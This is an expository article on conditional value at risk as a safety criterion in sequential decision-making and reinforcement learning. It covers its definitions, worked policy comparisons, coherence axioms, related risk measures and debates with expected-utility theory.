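# Conditional value at risk (CVaR) as a safety criterion in sequential decision-making

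## What conditional value at risk measures and where it enters a decision problem

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores an uncertain outcome by averaging its worst cases. The user chooses the fraction α of cases to average over, such as the worst 10 per cent. The measure comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk, and analysts use it to judge how badly a portfolio might do. Researchers in control, operations research and artificial intelligence have since used it to choose how a machine should act over many steps when a rare run of events could do serious harm.

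The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent, such as a robot, a program or a firm, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state that depends partly on chance. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on either the current state or the whole history. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, often with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. Because chance affects every step, the same policy can give different returns on different runs, so ranking policies requires summarizing each policy's distribution of returns as a single number.

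In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn policies by trial and error, the standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected (mean) return. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that this goal is practical because some policy that depends only on the current state always achieves the maximum. They also point out that an expectation weights each outcome by its probability alone, so the policy with the best average may still end in catastrophe on some runs.

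One alternative to ranking policies by expected return is to rank them by their worst possible return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a 1994 example by Matthias Heger that compares the two. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, where γ is the discount factor, but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. The other always returns 310 + 2γ. The first policy's expected return is only one point higher, and most people would choose the second, as the worst-case rule does. However, a worst-case learner that Chris Gaskett tested in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff was so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good.

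Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describe these two approaches as planning for a future of averages and planning for a future of misfortune, and they treat risk-averse criteria as a bridge between them. CVaR connects the two because it equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards 0.

### Two policies and three rankings

Write X for the return. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of X, the boundary of the worst α fraction:

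VaR(X; α) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α }

CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to that boundary:

CVaR(X; α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(X; u) du

Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, while policy B always returns 5. The mean of A is 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, so A beats B on the usual criterion, expected return.

VaR at α = 0.1 also favours A, and by a wider margin. Only 5 per cent of A's runs end at −50, so the boundary of the worst tenth lies among the good runs, at 10. It would still be 10 if A's bad outcome were −5,000. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out that VaR gives the smallest loss within the worst cases, when it is more natural to want the expected loss within them.

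CVaR reverses the ranking. The worst tenth of A's runs consists of the 5 per cent that end at −50 and another 5 per cent that end at 10, and the average of those is −20. B scores 5 at any level. The same bookkeeping works for every α of at least 0.05. The crash supplies 0.05 × (−50), runs ending at 10 fill the remaining α − 0.05, and dividing by α gives

CVaR(A; α) = 10 − 3/α

| α | VaR of A | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
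|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | −50 | −50 | 5 |

The two policies tie at α = 0.6, with A better above that value and B better below it. Even someone who averages over the worst half of outcomes would therefore choose B, which may be more cautious than "the worst half" first suggests. The definition does not specify α. Choosing it means deciding how much average performance to give up for a better tail, and in this example that choice determines which policy is selected.

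### Why the tail average needs care

Many texts define CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, where no single value has positive probability, but wrong for policy A. VaR at α = 0.1 is 10, and A never returns more than 10, so the condition holds on every run and the definition gives the mean over all runs, 7, rather than a tail average.

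The trouble is that one value carries 95 per cent of the probability, and the boundary of the worst tenth falls inside that block. Acerbi and Tasche repair the definition by subtracting the part of the block that lies outside the worst α. With q for the VaR, and 1{X ≤ q} equal to 1 when X is at most q and 0 otherwise, their formula for rewards reads

CVaR(X; α) = (1/α) ( E[X · 1{X ≤ q}] − q (P(X ≤ q) − α) )

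For A this is 10 × (7 − 10 × 0.9) = −20. We can also estimate CVaR by running policy A a thousand times, sorting the returns and averaging the lowest hundred. About fifty of those will be −50 and the rest 10, so their average will be close to −20. In a companion paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove that this average converges to CVaR as the number of runs grows.

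VaR has no such guarantee. At exactly α = 0.05, both −50 and 10 qualify as A's quantile, and a sample estimate keeps switching between them no matter how many runs it uses. CVaR also changes smoothly with α, while A's VaR jumps by 60 points at that level. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. For A at α = 0.1, the weights are one half each.

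Jumps of this kind are normal in planning problems. An MDP with finitely many states, actions and steps, and fixed rewards for each move, has finitely many possible returns, so its return distribution consists entirely of jumps.

### The same number from a maximisation and from an adversary

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a second route to CVaR, and most later algorithms start from it or from its dual. In terms of rewards it reads

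CVaR(X; α) = max over η of { η − E[(η − X)⁺]/α }

where (η − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of η, or zero if it does not. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, interpret η as an amount that the decision maker consumes today, before X is known. On that reading each unit of later shortfall costs 1/α, and any surplus above η counts for nothing.

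For A with α = 0.1, each unit of shortfall carries a penalty of 10. If η = 10, a crash leaves a shortfall of 60. Crashes happen 5 per cent of the time, so the average shortfall is 3, the penalty is 30, and the result is 10 − 30 = −20. Lowering η to 5 gives −22.5, and raising it to 11 gives −29 because the good runs then fall short too. The maximum is at η = 10, which is A's VaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proved this general pattern for losses in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, with a minimum in place of the maximum. One does not need to know VaR in advance, because the optimization produces it as a by-product, and one can search over η and the decision at the same time. For a portfolio with sampled market scenarios, the search becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

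They tested the method on a portfolio of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-cap stocks. They assumed normally distributed returns so that they had a known answer to compare with. Under that assumption, with a binding floor on the mean return and the small values of α used in practice, minimising the variance gives the same portfolio as optimising VaR or CVaR. CVaR therefore makes no difference to the choice in that setting, but it starts to matter when returns are lopsided, as A's are. Their 1999 paper also assumed away jumps "for simplicity", and a sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete cases.

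The third route is the dual representation. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) sets it equal to the maximisation formula. Imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor between 0 and 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest expected return the adversary can produce. At α = 0.1 the largest factor is 10. The adversary applies it to the crash, raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.5 and leaving 0.5 for the outcome of 10. The expected return is then −25 + 5 = −20, as before. At α = 0.6 the adversary can raise the probability of the crash only to 1/12, so the expected return is 5, which ties with B.

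In this version, CVaR reflects robustness to errors in the model as well as attitudes to luck. A policy with a high CVaR does well on average even if the model understates the chance of bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1/α. However, as Godbout and Durand note, multiplying a probability changes it only if it is above zero. If the model's designer left out the crash altogether, the adversary cannot add it, and shrinking α does not help.

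### Signs and levels

Here outcomes are rewards, α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages, and a higher CVaR is better. Conventions vary across the literature. Rockafellar and Uryasev use losses and a confidence level β = 1 − α, so their usual values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Acerbi and Tasche keep α but flip the sign, which makes A's expected shortfall +20.

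The convention sometimes changes within a page. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR as the average of the worst α of costs, then gives a weighting function that averages the worst 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the first averages the worst tenth of costs and the second averages the worst nine tenths. Hau and colleagues point out that the different formulations lead to identical preferences once rewards and levels match, but a reader comparing two papers still has to check which tail each one averages.

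### From finance to safety criteria

Richard Bellman formulated MDPs in the 1950s with expected reward as the goal. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced the first risk-sensitive version in 1972, replacing the return with an exponential function of it. CVaR came later, from finance. In the late 1990s Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out axioms for a "coherent" measure of risk, and because VaR failed one of them, finance researchers looked for a replacement. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) traces the line from Rockafellar and Uryasev's paper, published in 2000, to reinforcement learning, with Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott's 2011 treatment of CVaR in MDPs as its example. Related work on risk measures in MDPs began earlier, and Hau and colleagues cite examples from 1995 onwards.

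The newcomer did not at once look important to people who worked on safety. García and Fernández sorted the criteria for safe reinforcement learning into four groups:

- worst-case criteria;
- risk-sensitive criteria, which trade return against some measure of risk;
- constrained criteria, which maximise return within limits;
- everything else.

The last group included VaR and the one CVaR algorithm they discussed, which succeeded only on a toy MDP with 14 states. By 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, had restated the same four groups but listed CVaR under the risk-sensitive heading, which probably reflects how ordinary CVaR has become.

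CVaR can enter a safety problem through the objective or through a limit on cost. In the first case, the designer chooses the policy whose return has the highest CVaR. The designer then has to express every harm as a negative reward, and α alone sets the degree of caution. The second case builds on the constrained MDP, which tracks harm as a running cost separate from reward. The goal there is the highest expected return among policies whose expected cost stays below a threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues call the constrained MDP the prevalent formalism in the field. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the expected cost with the CVaR of the cost, which makes the constraint sensitive to the tail. Krokhmal and colleagues had already used CVaR limits in the same way for stock portfolios.

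Policy A's return can be split into a sure reward of 10 and a cost of 60 that occurs with probability 0.05. Its expected cost is 3, so a limit of 5 on expected cost allows A, which is chosen for its reward of 10. If the limit of 5 applies instead to the average over the worst tenth of costs, which is 30 for A, then A is ruled out and B, which has no cost, is chosen. The designer now has to choose both α and the limit. García and Fernández had already counted the choice of a threshold among the main drawbacks of constrained criteria, since a poor one makes the constraint either ineffective or too restrictive.

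### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

So far we have assumed a known crash probability of 0.05. Such randomness, which remains even when the model is exactly right, is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing which model or reward function is right. García and Fernández make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "inherent" and "parameter" uncertainty.

CVaR can measure the risk from random outcomes or from uncertainty about the model, depending on which distribution goes into the formula. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) applies it to a belief about models. Each candidate model gives the policy an expected cost, and the criterion averages those costs over the part of the belief where they are highest.

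The difference can determine whether A or B is preferred. Suppose A is known to crash in 5 per cent of runs. There is then only one model, under which A's mean return is 7, so CVaR over models is 7 at every α and A is preferred. Now suppose the designer is 90 per cent sure that A never crashes, but assigns 10 per cent probability to a model in which it crashes half the time. The overall chance of a crash is still 5 per cent, but A's mean return under the bad model is −20. CVaR over models at α = 0.1 is therefore −20, and B is preferred.

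For a single run, the two situations have the same odds, the same mean of 7, and the same CVaR of −20 when the average is over returns. Over a thousand runs, about fifty crash in the first situation, whereas in the second either none crash or about five hundred do.

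## Axioms for risk measures and the distortion family

The mean and VaR both ranked policy A above policy B, while CVaR at α = 0.1 ranked B above A, so a designer has to choose a measure before choosing a policy. One way to choose is to list the properties any sensible measure should have and see which measures have them. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) did this for finance with four properties and called a measure "coherent" if it had all of them. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) kept the four and added two for robots.

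Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms through an imaginary Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner has to deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the robot's costs, such as fuel, wear and crashes. Write Z for the random cost and D(Z) for the deposit. An agency that is neutral about risk would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the highest possible cost. The four coherence axioms limit what it may do in between:

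- Monotonicity: if Z is at most Z′ whatever happens, then D(Z) ≤ D(Z′). A robot that is cheaper in every circumstance never needs the larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: D(Z + c) = D(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. A certain extra cost of 100 adds exactly 100 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: D(kZ) = kD(Z) for any k ≥ 0. If every cost doubles, so does the deposit.
- Subadditivity: D(Z + Z′) ≤ D(Z) + D(Z′). Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

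A reward X has cost −X, and the score corresponding to the deposit is R(X) = −D(−X). The first three axioms keep their form for R, except that a higher reward now means a higher score. Subadditivity becomes superadditivity, R(X + Y) ≥ R(X) + R(Y).

### Two popular measures that fail

VaR satisfies every coherence axiom except subadditivity. Suppose two machines fail independently, each with probability 0.04, and each failure causes a loss of 100. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each machine's loss is 0, because the probability of failure is below 0.05. The probability that at least one machine fails is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 0.05, so the VaR of their combined loss is 100. The agency would therefore ask a single owner of both machines for a deposit of 100, even though it would ask for nothing if the machines had separate owners.

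The CVaR of each loss is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5 per cent of cases consists of the 0.16 per cent in which both machines fail, with a loss of 200, and 4.84 per cent in which one fails, with a loss of 100. The average loss over these cases, which is the pair's CVaR, is 103.2, below 80 + 80 = 160.

A more serious problem with VaR is that it can rank the riskier of two options as safer. A single larger machine that causes a loss of 200 with probability 0.04 has the same expected loss as the pair, 8, but is far more likely to cause a loss of 200. VaR is still lower for the larger machine (0 against 100), whereas CVaR is lower for the pair (103.2 against 160).

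Roboticists also often add a multiple of the variance to the expected cost. Majumdar and Pavone show that this can violate monotonicity. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely circumstances, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four. The first never costs more than the second, but its costs are more spread out, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.4375 for the second, and the robot picks the second. Majumdar and Pavone list this measure as satisfying none of the coherence axioms, but it does satisfy translation invariance, since adding a constant to the cost doesn't change the variance.

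### Two further axioms, and which ones to doubt

The first added axiom is comonotone additivity. Two costs are comonotone if neither ever rises when the other falls. Neither can then offset the other, so the deposit for both must equal the sum of their separate deposits. If a single fault sets off both machines in the example above, the joint loss is 200 with probability 0.04, and its CVaR is 160, the sum of the two machines' CVaRs of 80 each.

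The second addition is law invariance, which requires the same deposit for any two costs with the same probability distribution. A designer can then estimate risk from a record of costs without knowing which circumstance produced each one. However, no law-invariant measure of the single-run return can distinguish a known crash rate from uncertainty about which model is right when both give a single run the same odds.

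Majumdar and Pavone think that monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance should hold in any robotics application. They have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity in low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot might minimise the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. It cannot do these two tasks separately, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

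Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, instead doubt positive homogeneity. A position that is acceptable under a coherent measure stays acceptable at any scale. For example, a policy that earns 100 in 95 per cent of runs and loses 10 in the rest has a CVaR of 45 at α = 0.1. If all payoffs are multiplied by a million, the CVaR becomes 45 million and the policy remains acceptable, although one run in twenty now loses 10 million and may bankrupt the owner.

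Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom by saying that scaling all costs merely changes the unit of money. That is true of a switch from dollars to cents, but it does not follow that ten times the damage, measured in the same dollars, calls for only ten times the deposit. A designer who scales up a system faces the second case. The objection seems right to me for safety engineering, but dropping the axiom has the drawback that the measure then needs a parameter tied to the size of the stakes.

 

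The deposit interpretation also assumes that costs are in money, which Majumdar and Pavone list as a separate axiom. Without this assumption, translation invariance and positive homogeneity lose their plain meaning. Reinforcement learning rewards are usually numbers that a designer made up to steer the agent, which nobody can deposit. A deposit can pay for a damaged bumper, but it can cover an injury only after someone has put a price on injuries. Translation invariance also requires an owner with large reserves and an owner close to bankruptcy to rank the same policies in the same order.

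### Distortion functions

Majumdar and Pavone call the measures that satisfy all six axioms distortion risk measures. Each one comes from a distortion function g, which rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. For rewards, the score is an average of the quantiles of X, weighted by the slope of g:

R(X) = ∫₀¹ VaR(X; u) g′(u) du

If X has finitely many values, sort them from worst to best. Each value then gets as its weight the increase in g over its share of the cumulative probability. For policy A, the crash to −50 gets weight g(0.05) and the return of 10 gets the rest:

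R(A) = 10 − 60 · g(0.05)

Policy B scores 5 under every g, so it is preferred whenever g(0.05), the weight the measure gives to a 5 per cent chance of disaster, exceeds 1/12 (about 0.083).

| Measure | g(u) | g(0.05) | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u | 0.05 | 7 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 below α, 1 from α on | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | min(u/α, 1) | 0.5 | −20 |
| Wang transform, λ = 0.5 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ) | 0.126 | 2.4 |
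| Worse of two runs | 1 − (1 − u)² | 0.0975 | 4.15 |
| Worst case | 0 at u = 0, 1 above | 1 | −50 |

The worst case fits the integral only as a limit, because its distortion function g jumps at zero. Föllmer and Weber describe a measure called MINVAR, the expected value of the lowest of n independent returns. The "worse of two runs" is MINVAR with n = 2. Judging A by the worse of two runs is enough to make B the better choice.

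In the Wang transform, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and λ sets the degree of caution. Shaun Wang introduced the transform in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (2000) to price insurance and financial assets with one formula. In a 2002 article, he applied it to the cumulative distribution of an asset's value, which is the form suited to rewards. For a normally distributed reward, the transform lowers the mean by λ standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. Policy B becomes preferable to policy A once λ exceeds about 0.26. Unlike CVaR, the Wang transform gives some weight to every outcome, including the best.

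The slope of a concave g never increases. Since the slope at u is the weight on the u-quantile, worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones, which is a form of risk aversion. Concavity also makes the measure coherent. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely circumstances and a fixed list of a hundred weights. With a concave g, the measure gives the largest weight to the worst circumstance, the next largest to the second worst, and so on. No other assignment of the same weights gives a lower average.

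The score of the sum of two rewards, X and Y, uses a single assignment of weights, which may not be the harshest for both X and Y. The score of the sum is therefore at least the sum of the scores, as subadditivity requires. If X and Y are comonotone, the same assignment is harshest for both, and the score of the sum equals the sum of the scores. The argument fails for VaR because VaR doesn't use the harshest weights. It puts all its weight on a single quantile, and moving that weight to the worst outcome would give a lower average.

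### Building coherent measures from CVaRs

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, reached the same family by starting from weights on the quantiles. A spectral risk measure averages the quantiles using a weighting function φ. Acerbi proved that this measure is coherent exactly when φ is non-negative, never increases from worse to better outcomes, and integrates to 1. Up to technical details, φ is the slope of a concave distortion function g, so spectral measures and concave distortion measures are the same.

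CVaR's weighting function equals 1/α over the worst α fraction of outcomes and zero elsewhere, so CVaR ignores differences outside that tail. For example, a policy that returns −50 with probability 0.05, 10 with probability 0.05 and 1,000 otherwise has a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.1, the same as policy A. Acerbi notes that an investor who cares about differences outside the tail may find CVaR unsatisfactory at every α and would do better with weights that never reach zero.

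Mixing CVaRs at several levels produces such weights. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1 gives each outcome in the worst tenth a weight of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 and every other outcome a weight of 0.5. Policy A then scores (7 − 20)/2 = −6.5, and the thousand-point policy scores far higher. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, and *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) shows that this single mixture is its unique minimal representation.

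Shigeo Kusuoka proved a more general result in 2001. Drop comonotone additivity but keep law invariance and the four coherence axioms. Every measure that remains has the form

R(X) = inf over μ in M of ∫ CVaR(X; α) μ(dα)

where each μ is a set of mixing weights over levels and M is a collection of such mixtures. The measure computes each mixture of CVaRs and reports the lowest. CVaR is thus more than one example of a coherent measure, since the other law-invariant ones are built out of it.

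The theorem requires a probability space without atoms, meaning that every event of positive probability splits into smaller ones. Majumdar and Pavone state that the six axioms yield exactly the mixtures of CVaRs, but they state it for finite sets of outcomes, where it can fail. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3 and is sunny with probability 0.7, and nothing else is uncertain. The agency computes the expected cost twice, once as if the chance of rain were 0.8 and once as if it were 0.9, and requires the higher figure as a deposit. This rule satisfies all six axioms. It is law invariant because, with unequal probabilities, no two different assignments of costs to rain and sun have the same distribution. But it is not a mixture of CVaRs, because such a mixture is never below the expected cost. For a cost of 1 that arises only in sunshine, the expected cost is 0.7 and the rule requires a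 deposit of only 0.2. Adding a continuous source of randomness to the model, such as a spinning dial, restores the theorem.

CVaRs can also be used to check whether all risk-averse decision-makers would agree on a comparison. One return dominates another in the second order if every expected-utility maximiser with an increasing, concave utility function finds it at least as good. Föllmer and Weber explain that this holds exactly when the first return's CVaR is at least as high as the second's at every α. The CVaRs of A and B cross at α = 0.6, so neither policy dominates, and two risk-averse designers can rank them differently without either making a mistake.

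### Entropic risk, EVaR and optimized certainty equivalents

Several other measures are common in control and reinforcement learning, and they lie outside the distortion family. For rewards, the entropic risk measure is

R(X) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)]

where a larger γ > 0 means more caution. It tends to the mean as γ goes to 0 and to the worst case as γ grows. It keeps monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. It drops positive homogeneity, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, but it keeps a weaker property called convexity, which still ensures that a blend of two positions is no riskier than the weighted average of their risks. Föllmer and Weber build their survey around convex measures for this reason: they protect diversification without requiring risk to grow in proportion to scale.

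With γ = 0.1, policy A scores −20.5 and B scores 5, so B wins. If every reward is divided by ten, A returns 1 or −5 and B returns 0.5, and A wins with a score of about 0.6. CVaR at a fixed α would make the same choice at both scales. Entropic risk gives a designer more caution when more is at stake, but the designer has to choose γ in units that match the rewards.

Apart from the plain mean, entropic risk is the only measure of this kind that is also a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a utility maximiser would accept in exchange for a gamble. Föllmer and Weber trace this result to Bruno de Finetti. Because it is a certainty equivalent, entropic risk satisfies the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which CVaR can violate.

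Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the entropic value at risk (EVaR) in 2012. It restores positive homogeneity by optimising over γ:

EVaR(X; α) = sup over γ > 0 of { −(1/γ) log( E[exp(−γX)] / α ) }

Under CVaR, the adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α. EVaR instead limits the total distortion, measured by the relative entropy between the new distribution and the original, to at most log(1/α). At α = 0.1, this lets the adversary raise A's crash probability from 0.05 to about 0.885, so A scores about −43 under EVaR, compared with −20 under CVaR. EVaR is coherent and law-invariant, and it is never higher than CVaR at the same level. It is not comonotone additive, because the adversary's best response depends on the sizes of the losses as well as their order.

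Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle's optimized certainty equivalents put CVaR and entropic risk under one formula:

R(X) = sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

Here η is an amount taken now, and the concave utility function u gives the value of the later surplus or shortfall. If u(t) = min(t, 0)/α, the formula becomes Rockafellar and Uryasev's maximisation for CVaR. If u(t) = (1 − exp(−γt))/γ, it gives entropic risk. Under the usual normalisation of u, all these measures satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance, convexity and law invariance. They are positively homogeneous only if u consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, and then they reduce to mixtures of the mean and a CVaR. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses the family as the objective for a learning agent.

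| Measure | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Comonotone additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, CVaR, worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | no | yes |
| EVaR | yes | yes | no |
| Entropic risk | no | no | no |
| Optimized certainty equivalents | only for two-piece u | only for two-piece u | only for two-piece u |

All the measures in the table satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance.

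### How far axioms can take the choice

Axioms are useful for identifying measures that few people would defend once they saw the consequences, such as one that picks a controller that never does better than the alternative. They are a much weaker argument for caution. CVaR at every level and the worst case satisfy all six of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, but the mean does too, so someone who accepts all six can still maximise expected return.

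*An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2020) gives a set of axioms that singles out CVaR. The axioms include monotonicity, law invariance and "prudence", which requires that if a series of approximate models converges to the true loss, the risk computed from them must not end up below the true risk. The mean violates prudence. Suppose the true loss is always 1, and the k-th approximation adds a windfall of k with probability 1/k. The windfalls vanish in the limit, but every approximation has an expected loss of 0. CVaR with α below 1 is unaffected once the windfalls are rare enough, because it depends only on the worst cases.

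Wang and Zitikis's remaining axiom is "no reward for concentration". There must be some stress event, such as a financial crisis, for which the measure gives no discount for combining losses that are all at their worst during that event. Suppose two losses are zero except in two circumstances, each with probability 0.05. One loss is 100 in the first circumstance and 60 in the second, and the other is 60 in the first and 100 in the second. At α = 0.1, each loss has a CVaR of 80 and their sum has a CVaR of 160, so there is no discount. An equal mixture of CVaR at 0.05 and at 0.1 gives 90 for each loss but 160 for the sum, a discount of 20. Wang and Zitikis regard that discount as a mistake, since both losses occur in the same crisis. A designer might reasonably reply that the losses partly offset each other within the crisis.

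These four axioms imply that the risk measure is CVaR, and therefore coherent, but they do not determine α. Wang and Zitikis prove that α equals the probability of the stress event, so choosing the event determines α. Coherence also has a statistical drawback. Shapiro and Li (2026) prove in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can change the value of law-invariant coherent measures by any amount.

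Acerbi concluded that no admissible weighting function is a natural choice on financial grounds alone, and saw the choice as expressing the investor's own attitude to risk. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the application at hand. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method of this sort. It infers a distortion measure from people's choices between two options, allowing for inconsistent answers, and then optimises a policy for that measure.

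Someone who picks B over A reveals only that g(0.05) is above 1/12, which for CVaR means that α is below 0.6. Estimating the rest of the curve takes more questions, with different crash probabilities and sure payments. Even a precise estimate would describe only the people who answered, and the designer would still have to decide whether their attitude to risk suits a machine whose failures may harm someone else.

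## Tail averages against expected value: arguments from rational choice

CVaR's attitude to risk is a useful guide for a designer only if it is sensible. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory holds that an agent should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The entry lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. If the theory is right, CVaR is at best a rule of thumb, and a designer worried about crashes should penalise them in the reward and then maximise the expected reward.

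### Pricing the catastrophe

The strongest support for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities, and in its usual modern form it has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
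- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery Z.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it gave every outcome a utility and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. The theorem doesn't require utility to be proportional to money or reward, so the agent can be very cautious about both.

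Policy A has a higher mean than policy B, 7 against a certain 5, even though A crashes in 5 per cent of runs and scores −50 when it does. A designer who finds it reckless to rank A above B presumably thinks a crash is worse than −50. On the expected-value view, the designer should work out how much worse and correct the figure. If the correct figure is below −90, B has the higher mean. Any caution added after that correction would penalise the same harm twice.

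When crashes are rare, using CVaR has much the same effect as raising the penalty for a crash. Suppose a run returns 10 without a crash and −50 with one. If a policy crashes with probability p, and p is at most 0.1, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 − 600p, which is exactly the mean it would have if a crash returned −590. The resemblance ends once p exceeds α, because crashes already fill the worst tenth of runs and further crashes leave CVaR at −50. A policy that crashes in 10 per cent of runs therefore has the same CVaR as one that crashes in 90 per cent, although their means are 4 and −44.

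### The independence axiom

For any α above 0, CVaR satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity. It violates independence. Take α = 0.5 and compare a sure −60 with an even gamble on −100 or 0, then mix each of them half and half with a sure 100:

| Option | CVaR on its own | CVaR after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Sure −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Even gamble on −100 or 0 | −100 | −50 |

The worst half of the gamble on its own is −100. After the mixing, the 100s make up the better half of the probability, so the worst half is the entire gamble, which averages −50. An agent that maximizes CVaR would have rejected this risk before the mixing, but is now neutral about it because of the chance of a good outcome elsewhere.

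A defender of expected utility will find this hard to excuse, because the agent's choice matters only if the 100 doesn't come up. In that case the agent faces the original pair, from which it prefers the sure −60. If it can reconsider at that point, it will therefore want to reverse its plan.

The maximisation formula for CVaR shows why the violation occurs. For any single lottery, CVaR equals the expected value of a utility function with a kink at the lottery's VaR, below which each unit of shortfall reduces utility by 1/α. The kink's position therefore depends on the lottery, whereas an expected-utility maximiser applies the same utility function to every lottery.

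*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) studies the family that contains both CVaR and entropic risk. Among its monotone members, only entropic risk and the mean keep their rankings when a fair coin mixes a third lottery into each option, as independence requires. Entropic risk changes its rankings with scale, so a designer who stays within this family and wants some caution has to give up either independence or indifference to scale.

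### One episode or a thousand

CVaR also depends on what counts as one outcome, even when the rewards and α stay the same. At α = 0.1, a single episode of A has a CVaR of −20. The average return over 1,000 independent episodes has the same mean of 7, but its standard deviation is only about 0.41, so its CVaR is about 6.3. B's CVaR is 5 for any number of episodes, and A's exceeds it once the average covers roughly 150 episodes.

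Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly considers it natural to be risk-neutral when a policy runs many times, because fluctuations between runs average out. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. The expected gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money overall after a hundred tosses is only about 7 per cent. They suggest that AI agents may turn rare decisions into frequent ones, and that even cautious users might then act more like expected-value maximisers.

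Someone whose utility rises with final wealth need not pick the option with the highest mean each time, however many independent repetitions there are. A commenter on the essay *On expected utility, part 1* argues that with enough repetitions they should, but exponential utility, which underlies entropic risk, is a counterexample. The entropic risk of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their entropic risks. At γ = 0.1, a thousand episodes of A therefore score a thousand times −20.5, and B's advantage per episode is the same as in a single episode.

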